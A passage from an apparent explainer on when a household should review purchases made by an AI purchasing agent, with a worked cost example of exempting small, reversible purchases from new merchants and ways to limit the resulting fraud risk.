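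A merchant that partly matches one the buyer knows needs different treatment from one that is entirely unfamiliar. An unfamiliar shop may just be new to the buyer, but a known name with an unknown domain is more suspicious because it could be an impostor. A known shop that suddenly asks for a bank transfer instead of a card payment resembles a supplier that emails new bank details, and the buyer should confirm the request through the shop's usual website or app.

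### A household example

Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases a month for a household, and 10 are from new merchants. If the household must review every purchase from a new merchant, it will review 120 a year. At two minutes each, that is four hours.

The household could exempt any purchase that costs less than $50, is made with a card that has dispute rights, involves no repeat charges, and goes to a merchant that a payment processor has checked. In the table, seven of the 10 purchases are assumed to qualify. All the figures in this example are invented.

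| Purchases from new merchants | Per month | Per year | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, reversible and from checked merchants | 7 | 84 | No |
| Larger card purchases | 2 | 24 | Yes |
| Bank transfers and subscriptions | 1 | 12 | Yes |
| Total | 10 | 120 | 36 reviews |

The exemption reduces the reviews from 120 to 36 a year and saves almost three hours, but nobody will look at the other 84 purchases before payment. If one in 200 of those is a fraud and the average loss is $30, the household would lose about $12.60 a year before any refunds.

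Some of those losses would happen even with reviews. If reviews catch half of the frauds, the exemption costs the household about $6.30 a year, or about $2.20 for each hour it saves. If fraud were ten times as common, the exemption would cost $63 a year, or about $22 for each hour saved, and some households might prefer to review the purchases.

The household could also have a second model check the 84 exempt purchases, then review only the ones the model flags as suspicious. At the average false alarm rate in *ScamWorld*, this would add three or four unnecessary reviews a year.

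The exemption could cost more than the estimated average loss. A household may not notice a $20 charge for something that never arrived, or may notice too late to dispute it, and a processor's check may have missed a dishonest merchant. The price limit still keeps the total below $350 a month.

A scammer could also get around the rule by making a small sale first, much as a thief might start with a small invoice. The household can prevent this by not counting exempt purchases as payment history, so a merchant it has paid $20 still counts as new for a $900 order.
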